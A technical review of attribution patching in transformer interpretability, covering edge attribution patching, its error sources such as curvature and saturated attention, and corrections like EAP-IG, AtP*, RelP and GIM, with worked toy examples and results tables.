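Attribution patching gives the same estimate for mean ablation as for resample ablation averaged over random inputs. The gradient g is computed on the original input, so it is the same whichever random input supplies the replacement activation A. Averaging g·(A − a) therefore gives g·(μ − a), where a is the original activation and μ is the mean of A. The exact effects differ by about ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation and Σ is the covariance of A. The estimate misses this difference because it uses only first derivatives.

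In the tanh model with b = 0, where a is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, the difference disappears:

| Ablation | Estimate, a = 2 | Exact, a = 2 | Estimate, a = 0 | Exact, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −0.57 | −3.86 | 0 | 0 |
| mean | −0.28 | −0.81 | +4 | +3.05 |
| resample | −0.28 | −1.93 | +4 | +1.93 |

Drawing random inputs therefore wastes computation if the experimenter averages signed estimates. The estimates for random replacement and mean ablation can still differ if the experimenter averages absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do to stop positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling. Suppose a site holds 1, and the random replacements are 0 and 2. The signed estimates average to zero, which matches the estimate for mean ablation, but the absolute estimates average to the size of the gradient.

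Estimating a zero ablation requires no second prompt. Nanda uses this estimate to score every attention weight in a run, multiplying the weight by its gradient. He leaves out the minus sign, so a positive score means that the attention raises the metric. With these scores, he quickly found many of the important heads in the IOI task, as well as the tokens they attend to. Without a matched prompt, however, the scores also highlight attention that helps the model predict that a name should come next.

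For steering, the estimate is proportional to the coefficient, so it can't show where the effect levels off. In the tanh model with a = b = 0 and v = 2, the estimates for coefficients of 1 and 2 are 8 and 16, while the exact effects are 3.86 and 4.00. The estimate is more useful for comparing sites, because an experimenter can compute g·v for the same vector at every layer and position without any steered runs. Setting the coefficient still requires them.

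Estimates for separate parts of one layer can be added. The score for a head at all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, and the score for an attention block is the sum over its heads. Across layers, whether the sum is right depends on the intervention. In the earlier example, where y = 3x and M = x + 2y, suppose x is higher by 1 in the source run, so y is higher by 3. The estimates are 7 for patching x and 6 for patching y. Patching both raises M by only 7, because changing x already brings y to its source value. Steering by adding 1 to x and 3 to y raises M by 13, because y rises by the added 3 and by another 3 through x. The sum of the two estimates, 13, therefore matches the effect of steering at both sites but overestimates the effect of patching both, even though this network is linear.

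### Edge attribution patching

Edges benefit even more, because there are so many of them. Nanda had already described the calculation, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. The estimate for the edge from component i to component j is:

edge score = (patch difference in the output of i) · (gradient with respect to the input of j)

This gradient includes only the influence that passes through j. Nanda suggests imagining a separate copy of the residual stream that only j reads, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy.

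One backward pass is enough for all edges because the input to j is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Changing any one output changes the sum by the same amount, so every edge into j has the same gradient. Multiplying a matrix of patch differences (one row per sender) by a matrix of gradients (one column per receiving input) scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small at once. Layer normalization, which is applied to the sum before it reaches the component, is not linear, so Nanda treats its scaling factor as a constant. The scores of all edges into an input then add up to the estimate for patching the whole input.

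To find a circuit, Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. They checked the rankings against circuits people had worked out for IOI, the greater-than task and completing a Python function's documentation. Edge attribution patching separated the edges of these circuits from the rest better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, since disrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers mostly had positive ones.

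The approximation's success is surprising, especially as its scores matched those from exact patches only loosely on the documentation task. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard. A method could also do well on the test by ranking the right edges highly, even if it got the sizes of their effects wrong.

*Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 GPU to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Edge attribution patching took less than ten seconds, as did a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

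In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) used that variant to score more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Exact patching would have been impractical, since even one prompt pair per kind would have taken about five million runs. When Sun compared the edge rankings, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number formed separate groups. Swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. A model that had fully learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter should handle both groups the same way.

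*Reason to Rote* (2025) used edge attribution patching to study memorization. It searched for the circuits a model uses to solve new problems and those it uses to reproduce wrong labels from its training data, and found that the first were often contained in the second. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models balance parentheses, also tried the method, but the circuits it found reproduced too little of the behaviour. The paper instead restricted its search to attention heads, which made exact patching feasible.

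### Sparse features

For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the patch difference is the change in a single number times a fixed direction. If feature f has direction v, its score is:

feature score = (f_source − f) × (g·v)

The earlier feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), and a patch lowers it from 5 to 2. If the gradient at that site is (1, 0.5), then g·v = 1 and the estimated effect is (2 − 5) × 1 = −3. The reconstruction error gets a score in the same way, from the difference between its values in the two runs. The scores of all features and the error add up to the estimate for patching the whole activation, because their patch differences add up to δ.

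Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe attribution patching as standard in large-scale circuit tracing and in work on sparse feature circuits, such as those of Marks and colleagues. Li and Subramani used two of its variants to test whether circuits are specific to a task. For 500 prompt pairs, plain attribution patching would take about as much computation as 2,000 forward passes, not counting the autoencoders, while exact patching would need millions of runs.

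Attribution patching saves less computation when few features are active. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons. A short prompt would have few enough active features to patch each one exactly, at least in a small model.

### Nanda's first tests

Nanda compared estimates with exact patches on IOI in GPT-2 small. He plotted one against the other for components of different sizes, restoring activations after a change to the second name. The results depended strongly on what he patched:

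| What he patched | Agreement with exact patches |
|---|---|
| whole residual stream | poor |
| output of the first MLP | poor |
| outputs of the other MLPs and the attention blocks | good |
| head outputs | good |
| queries, keys, values and attention weights | good |

The residual stream estimates agreed poorly with actual patching, but they still roughly showed how information moved between positions. Nanda attributes the poor agreement partly to the size of these patches relative to the rest of the stream. He had expected the estimate to work almost perfectly near the last layer, where little computation remains, but the final layer normalization prevented this. The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and he sees little reason to expect a straight line between two names' vectors to be meaningful.

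The head scores recovered the broad outline of the known circuit, and the edge scores recovered some of its connections. For one S-inhibition head, the strongest inputs came through its values, from two induction heads and a duplicate-token head, and its output affected the queries of several name movers. This fits the mechanism Wang and colleagues found. More surprisingly, a name mover also seemed to affect the queries of the negative name movers in later layers.

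Nanda suggests that the nonlinear parts of the backup heads' response to a damaged name mover largely cancel over a full patch. The gradient captures only the start of the response, so the estimate can flag a backup head even where the exact patch has little effect. This is an error in estimating the patch's effect, but it may point the experimenter to a component worth examining.

These tests used one small model and one task whose circuit was already known, and Nanda calls the project incomplete. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-scoring sites with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues check sites in order, starting with the largest absolute score. For the 2,160 head sites in GPT-2 small, checking the top 100 takes 100 more runs and removes any false positives among them. These checks can't find an important site that the estimate wrongly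 ranked near the bottom, so both papers treat false negatives as the more serious problem.

Syed and colleagues also run ACDC on only the edges that edge attribution patching has kept. On the documentation task, this combination matched the known circuit better than edge attribution patching alone. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest that ordinary patching may be better from the start. GPT-2 small has only 180 residual-stream sites on a 15-token prompt, one per layer and position, so an experimenter can patch them all exactly in fewer runs than a sweep over its heads and positions would take.

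## How far the estimate is from the exact patch

Attribution patching misestimates the effect of a patch when the slope of the metric changes between the original activation and the replacement. The error depends on how sharply the metric curves and how far the patch moves the activation.

### The curvature term and the remainder

Zhang and Wang write the error E, which is the exact effect minus the estimate, as a sum of two parts:

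E = Δ − g·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

As before, g is the gradient and δ is the patch difference, written as a column of numbers; δᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, evaluated here in the receiving run before the patch. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for entry i changes as entry j moves. δᵀHδ is a single number, the sum of δᵢ × Hᵢⱼ × δⱼ over all pairs of entries. Φ is the remainder, which exists because the curvature can change along the patch.

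In an earlier example, g = (2, −1) and δ = (0.5, 0.3) gave an estimate of 0.7. Suppose H has 2 and −4 on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Then δᵀHδ = 2 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.44, and the curvature term is half of that, 0.22. With no remainder, the exact effect would be 0.7 + 0.22 = 0.92.

Halving the length of a patch halves the estimate but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. The remainder shrinks even faster, because it can't exceed L₃|δ|³/6, where L₃ is a limit on how quickly the curvature changes along the patch. For small patches, the curvature term therefore makes up nearly all of the error. For large ones, it may not. The tanh model shows this, because a patch of length 2 covers most of its curve:

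| Patch of a in M = 4·tanh(a + b) | Estimate | Curvature term | Remainder | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 2, with b = 0 | 8 | 0 | −4.14 | 3.86 |
| from 0 to 2, with b = 1 | 3.36 | −5.12 | 2.69 | 0.93 |
| from 2 to 0, with b = 2 | −0.011 | −0.021 | −0.109 | −0.141 |

To check the limit on the remainder in real models, Zhang and Wang measured the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch and estimated L₃ from how much it changed between these points. The resulting limit held for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The limit always holds with the true L₃, so where it failed, the three points probably missed where the curvature changed fastest. In GPT-2, these failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the typical L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. A change in the first layer passes through more nonlinear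 computation before it reaches the output.

### Saturation, normalisation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for sites that attribution patching ranks far too low and found that saturated attention was the cause in many cases. When a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that key's position follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the weight starts at 0.998 and the patch lowers the position's attention score by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02 and misses 98% of the change.

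They found signs of this in Pythia-12B with the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" and a matching prompt about Beijing. Many of the sites that the estimate ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight a lot. Values don't have this problem, since a head's output is a weighted sum of values and the weights stay fixed when only a value changes.

Layer normalization causes errors in the estimate when a patch replaces much of the residual stream. A simple version of it divides a vector by its length. Suppose the receiving run has (1, 0) and the source run has (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the correct output after the patch is (0, 1). At (1, 0), the gradient along the first entry is zero because a small change there alters only the vector's length, which normalization removes. The estimate therefore changes only the second entry, giving (1, 1). This method would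 be nearly correct for a small patch, but here the error is as long as the correct output.

The third cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect, which reaches the output through the residual stream alone, and its indirect effects, which pass through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effects sum to −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effects by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

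Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation between direct and indirect effects could explain three neurons whose effects the estimate had badly underestimated. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect and got 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two neurons fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect to cancel, so its underestimate must have another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel each other. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so it matters less when the experimenter averages over many pairs.

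### Curvature inside a component and after it

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response to a patch, not from the nonlinear function at the patched component. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function, they compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the final metric. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in three model families, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

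This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and h = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives:

curvature of M in z = (gradient of M in h) × f″(z) + (curvature of M in h) × f′(z)²

The first term is the local part, and it multiplies f″(z) by the neuron's influence on the metric. Zhang and Wang used f″(z) without that factor. Two neurons with the same f″(z) can push the metric in opposite directions, so f″(z) alone should correlate poorly with the total even if the second term were zero.

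Their own measurements suggest that the local function matters a great deal for neurons. An exact patch has the same effect just before a neuron's activation function as just after it, because the function's output depends only on its input. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of the estimate was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. Most of the error on neuron inputs therefore seems to come from the activation function. The argument is sounder for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so any curvature must come from later computation.

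### The measured errors

The broadest measurements of the uncorrected error also come from Zhang and Wang, who ran exact patches and estimates on attention heads in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. They swapped the names in the IOI prompts, and replaced the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary in the factual completion and greater-than prompts. They used 35 to 280 prompts for each combination of model and task.

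They report the top-5 relative error:

top-5 relative error = (average absolute error on the five heads with the largest exact effects) / (largest exact effect − smallest exact effect)

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
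| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

When the error on this measure is 20%, individual estimates can be off by more than 20% of the exact effect. Suppose the five largest effects are 3, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the smallest effect in the model is 0, and every estimate is half the exact effect. The average error is 0.59, and dividing it by the range of 3 gives about 20%.

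Factual completion has the largest error in every model tested on it and another task. Larger models don't have clearly smaller errors. The columns differ in both the task and how the prompt was altered, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Factual completion used random tokens, which are a harsher change than the token swaps that Zhang and Nanda recommend, but the greater-than task also used random tokens and mostly had smaller errors. The 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B is hard to compare with the rest because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens.

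The metric made less difference. On neurons in one layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference and 40.9% for log-probability, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The replacement value mattered more in Gemma-2-2B, where the median error on heads was 7.4% with a random token, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zeros.

The type of component also matters. These are medians over all the components tested, so they give small effects as much weight as large ones:

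| What the patch replaces | Median error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| output of one head | 4.1–7.4% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| neuron after its activation function | 4.3–6.2% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| neuron before its activation function | 32.8–35.4% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | GPT-2, Pythia-410M |
| output of a whole MLP | 45.6% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

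Except for neuron inputs, the estimate is accurate for small pieces of the model and inaccurate for large ones, as Nanda found. Zhang and Wang also split the residual stream at two layers of GPT-2 into sparse autoencoder features. On IOI, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects.

The estimates are accurate for the parts but not for the whole because the parts' estimates add up to the estimate for the whole, while their exact effects don't add up to its exact effect. Suppose a patch has a curvature term of 1 and we split it into ten equal steps in the same direction. Each step alone has a curvature term of 0.01, so the ten separate errors total only 0.1. The other 0.9 appears only when the steps happen together.

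Errors look much smaller when the measure covers every component. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, using the logit difference. They divided the total absolute error by the total absolute effect and got 1.5% on IOI, 1.8% on factual completion and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement. The same model has a top-5 relative error of 60.8% on heads in factual completion. The two papers also differ in the components, the metric and the choice of altered prompt, so neither paper's figures apply to attribution patching in general.

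### Errors in size, in rank, and missed components

Estimates can get the sizes of effects wrong and still rank the components correctly, as they would if every estimate were twice the exact effect. The ranking is enough to choose which heads to examine, but an experimenter who wants to say that a head accounts for 30% of a behaviour needs accurate sizes.

Kramár and colleagues judged their estimates only by how they ranked the sites, because they intended to check the top sites with exact patches. They present no evidence about how close the estimated effect sizes are to the exact ones. The ranking held up fairly well even when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so each patch changed much more than a single name.

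Zhang and Wang measured how well the estimate ordered the heads with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of heads. It is 1 if all pairs are in the right order and 0 if half of them are. Their results ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, meaning that between 68% and 86% of pairs were in the right order. The last column of the table gives the share of the five most important heads that were also in the estimate's top five.

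| Model and task | Top-5 relative error | Rank correlation | Top five heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 0.72 | 47% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 0.69 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 0.65 | 87% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 0.58 | 74% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 0.57 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 0.41 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 0.35 | 82% |

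The setting with the best rank correlation has the largest size error and finds the fewest of the top heads, while the setting with the worst correlation finds 82% of them. A model with 384 heads has 73,536 pairs of heads, and only ten of those pairs lie within the top five. The correlation therefore depends mostly on heads with tiny effects, whose order hardly matters when looking for a circuit. Part of the mismatch also comes from averaging, because the correlations compare scores averaged over all prompts, while the last column appears to average the results of separate prompts, and heads are harder to rank on a single prompt.

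An experimenter can miss an important component if its estimated effect is too small. In GPT-2, over 50 IOI prompts, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Its estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. An experimenter who kept the 26 heads with the largest estimates would have found 25 of the true top 26 and missed only L4H11.

If the experimenter checks heads with exact patches in order of their estimates, L4H11 is the 27th head checked. With a perfect order, seven checks would have been enough. Kramár and colleagues compare methods this way, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the K most important sites. Size errors and false alarms raise the count only by the passes needed to check them, but a single badly underrated site can make it very large.

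Nobody knows the true order, so the experimenter has to stop checking at some point. Kramár and colleagues give a way to limit how large a missed effect could be. They patch random subsets of the sites together, including each site with a probability such as 1%. For each site, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average for those with it. If effects roughly add, the difference estimates that site's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on it at a chosen level of confidence. The limit can be loose when there are few subsets, and strong interactions between sites bias it.

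### A warning sign for single estimates

Zhang and Wang propose a score that indicates which estimates to distrust, without running the exact patch:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. The score divides the curvature term by the estimate because the exact effect, which would be a more natural denominator, is unknown at this stage.

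In the earlier example with M = 2 + a², the estimate was 1 and the curvature term 0.25, so the score is 0.25. The actual error is also 25% of the estimate, because this function has no remainder. L4H11 has a score of 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest. This score implies a curvature term of 0.23, but the estimate is too low by 0.59. The score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, although the remainder accounts for more of the error than the curvature term does.

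In the tanh model, the patch with b = 1 has a score of 1.52 and the patch with b = 2 has a score of about 2. Both scores correctly indicate bad estimates. With a = b = 0, however, the score is 0 because tanh has no curvature at its centre, even though the estimate is off by 4.14.

Zhang and Wang prove that the score is close to the relative error when the remainder is small compared with the curvature term. Their guarantee doesn't cover this example because the curvature term is zero. They advise using the upper limit on the remainder instead. Here L₃ is 8, so the limit is 8 × 2³ / 6 ≈ 10.7. This limit is correct but loose, and computing it requires knowing how the curvature changes away from the starting point. Halfway along the patch, at a = 1, the curvature is −2.56, so one more measurement there would have revealed the problem.

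In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score detected bad estimates, those with relative errors above 50%, with an AUC of 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (the precision).

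These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those the score didn't flag. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high score is only a reason to check it. The share of components flagged also varies a lot between tests. In another test on this model, the same threshold flagged only 7%.

Many of the mistakes seem to involve very small patches and effects. When Zhang and Wang sorted components into four groups by the length of the patch, the AUC was above 0.97 in every group except the one with the shortest patches. Sorting by exact effect gave the same pattern. When the exact effect is close to zero, a trivial error can exceed 50% of it, and missing such an error matters little.

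### Patterns in the errors

Zhang and colleagues found that an exact measurement of one component reveals something about the others, and that averaging over many prompts does not remove most of the error. The errors are therefore not independent noise.

A few components can account for most of the error. In GPT-2, the four worst components produced 80% of it. These aren't necessarily the components with the largest effects, because a large effect can pass through a nearly linear part of the network.

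Errors on the same prompt also tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors for all the neurons in a layer on each prompt in Gemma-2-9B. At least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% of cases on IOI, 51% on factual completion and 47% on subject-verb agreement. This would almost never happen if the thousands of errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

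The tanh model suggests one way that errors can come to share a sign. With a = b = 0, the estimates for restoring a and for restoring b are both too high by 4.14, because both components affect the output through the same flattening curve. In a real network, many components feed into the same later attention heads, MLPs and normalization. If one of these later parts is saturated, it could distort the estimates for all the components that feed into it in the same direction.

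The same components have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues split their measurements on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into two sets of prompts and compared each head's error in one set with its error in the other. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.81 for factual completion, 0.69 in both models for IOI, and 0.57 and 0.62 for subject-verb agreement. These correlations cover only the 87 to 137 heads measured in both sets. The procedure picked heads with large estimates, so the correlations may not hold for other heads.

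Because the errors recur, a larger dataset doesn't remove them. After each head's effect was averaged over 100 prompts, 90% to 98% of the total absolute error still had the same sign. The average estimates can therefore settle on the wrong values as prompts accumulate, so their stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

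## Reducing the error and what it costs

In the tanh model with b = 0, raising a from 0 to 2 has an effect of 3.86, but attribution patching predicts 8. It uses only the slope at the start of the patch, which is 4, but the slope falls to 0.28 by the end. Researchers have tried to reduce this kind of error by taking gradients at several points, changing the rules of the backward pass, adding the curvature, or running some of the patches exactly.

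### Averaging the gradient along the patch

The exact effect of a patch equals the average slope along it times the patch difference. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, estimates that average from the gradients at several points between the receiving activation and the source activation. In the toy patch, the slopes at the midpoints of four equal intervals are 3.76, 2.39, 1.12 and 0.46. Their average is 1.93, and multiplying it by the patch difference of 2 gives an estimated effect of 3.86.

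Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, with only one site moved. For ten points on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which comes to about 25 GPU-days for one task. They call this infeasible. It would be a poor choice even on a faster machine, because patching all 1,024 heads exactly takes one forward pass per head, a tenth as many, and no backward passes.

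The practical version, EAP-IG, moves all the sites together. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced it in 2024, combining edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. In its usual form, it runs the network on several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, averages each edge's gradient over the blends, and multiplies that average by the patch difference. Ten blends take ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. Zhang and Wang timed it at 4.9 seconds for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain edge attribution patching.

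Moving everything together changes the question, as the toy models show when a and b both go from 0 to 2:

| How the components combine | Exact effect of a alone | Score for a when both move | Exact effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| roughly "A or B", 4·tanh(a + b) | 3.86 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| "A and B", a·b | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| plain sum, a + b | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The scores for a and b always add up to the effect of patching both, so each score is a share of the joint effect. A share equals the effect of patching that component alone only in the plain sum.

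EAP-IG circuits also vary when the search is repeated. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. In one set of results, the average overlap ranged from 0.64 for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.64 share about 78% of their edges. The paper also compared plain edge attribution patching with exact edge ablation. The estimated scores were generally smaller than the exact effects but varied more relative to their average, so a ranking based on a handful of prompts is less stable when it uses estimates.

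### Changing the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, which adds two fixes for the failures they had found. The first deals with saturated attention. When a patch changes a query or a key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. In the earlier example, where a patch cut an attention weight from 0.998 to 0.12, this gives the full drop of 0.88 instead of 0.02.

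The second repair reduces cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time leaving out the gradient that flows through that layer, and averaging the absolute scores. For example, if a site has a direct effect of +10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 through one later layer, the two sum to 0.1 and the site looks unimportant. The pass that omits this layer gives 10, which raises the site's average. The averaged score is useful for ranking sites but doesn't estimate the size of an effect. Deeper models also need more backward passes.

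Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP*, which lowered the median error over the heads of Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. But they describe their version as making the softmax linear, whereas the original recomputes it, so the original's error may be different.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a prediction back to the input. Most of them treat some quantity as a constant:

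- the factor by which layer normalization rescales a vector
- the attention weights
- the factor by which an activation function such as GELU multiplies its input

Each of these can reduce or increase the error, depending on the patch. In the earlier example, where a patch replaced (1, 0) with (0, 1), freezing the normalization factor gives the correct output, (0, 1), instead of (1, 1). If the source vector were (0, 2), the correct output would still be (0, 1), but freezing the factor would give (0, 2).

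Holding the activation function's factor constant means using the slope of a straight line from zero to the current value. Treating tanh this way gives a slope of 3.86/2 = 1.93 at a = 2. The estimated effect of setting a to zero is then −3.86, which is exact, while the ordinary gradient gives −0.57. The slope at zero is 4 with either method, so the estimate for the restoring patch from 0 to 2 stays at 8.

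RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates correlated better with the exact effects, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP, though a correlation can be high even if every estimate is off by the same factor. In a search for feature circuits behind subject-verb agreement, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten points.

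The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. A likely reason is that RelP holds the attention weights constant, which blocks every route through queries and keys. RelP therefore gives the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit no credit for changing the name movers' queries.

Attribution graphs freeze the same quantities. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced them to show how sparse features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The method replaces each MLP's computation with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce MLP outputs from sparse features, and adds an error term so that the result matches the original model on that prompt. It then holds the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the ordinary run. This makes the connections between active features linear, so the strength of an edge is the first feature's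 activation times a fixed weight, with no error from curvature.

The drawback is that the graph describes the frozen model. For an IOI prompt, it could show information about "Mary" moving to the last token, but not why the name movers attended to Mary rather than John. It also leaves out changes in normalization and includes error terms without showing what produced them. An exact patch in the original model includes all of these effects, so its result can disagree with the graph even when every edge is calculated correctly.

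### Gradients for joint changes

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces gradient interaction modifications (GIM), a method for estimating the effect of changing several components together. GIM freezes the normalization factor, as RelP does, but lets gradients pass through the attention weights in an altered form.

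The modification deals with redundant attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with the value 1 and ignores a third with the value 0. Its output is 1. Lowering the first position's attention score only shifts weight to the second, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both scores drop. The gradient for each score is close to zero, which is accurate for a change to one score but does not show that the two positions together determine the output.

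GIM recomputes the attention weights in the backward pass with a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. The third position then gets some weight, and the gradients for the first two no longer vanish. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

GIM also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input X = 3, a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15. The product of the query and key is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient with respect to X is 120, so the estimated drop is 120 × 3 = 360, twice the true effect.

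Halving the gradient is correct if all of X changes, but not if only a small part of it does. Suppose X is the sum of 30 heads' outputs of 0.1 each, and the experimenter removes one head. The product falls from 180 to 20 × 2.9² = 168.2, a drop of 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 12, while GIM predicts 6, about half the true effect. But GIM's scores for all 30 heads add up to 180, the correct effect of removing them together, while the ordinary gradient's scores add up to 360.

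Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a change always affects all the interacting attention scores. They also acknowledge that halving is a crude correction when a component contributes more to the query than to the key.

### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the first term it leaves out, ½δᵀHδ. A program can compute this term without building the matrix H. It runs one backward pass to get the gradient g, then a second backward pass, with g·δ as the metric, to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ gives the curvature along the patch.

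In the toy case, one such correction leaves the estimate at 8, because tanh has no curvature at zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. Two steps give 4.40 and five give 3.90. Each step takes two backward passes, so two steps take as many as the four midpoint gradients that gave 3.86. For a smooth metric, the error of both methods shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With the same number of backward passes, however, the leading error term of the midpoint method is a sixteenth as large.

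The table gives their top-5 relative errors for attention heads before and after correction. The integrated gradients here are the compute-intensive kind that move one head at a time.

| Model and task | No correction | One curvature step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
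| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% | 39.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
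| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
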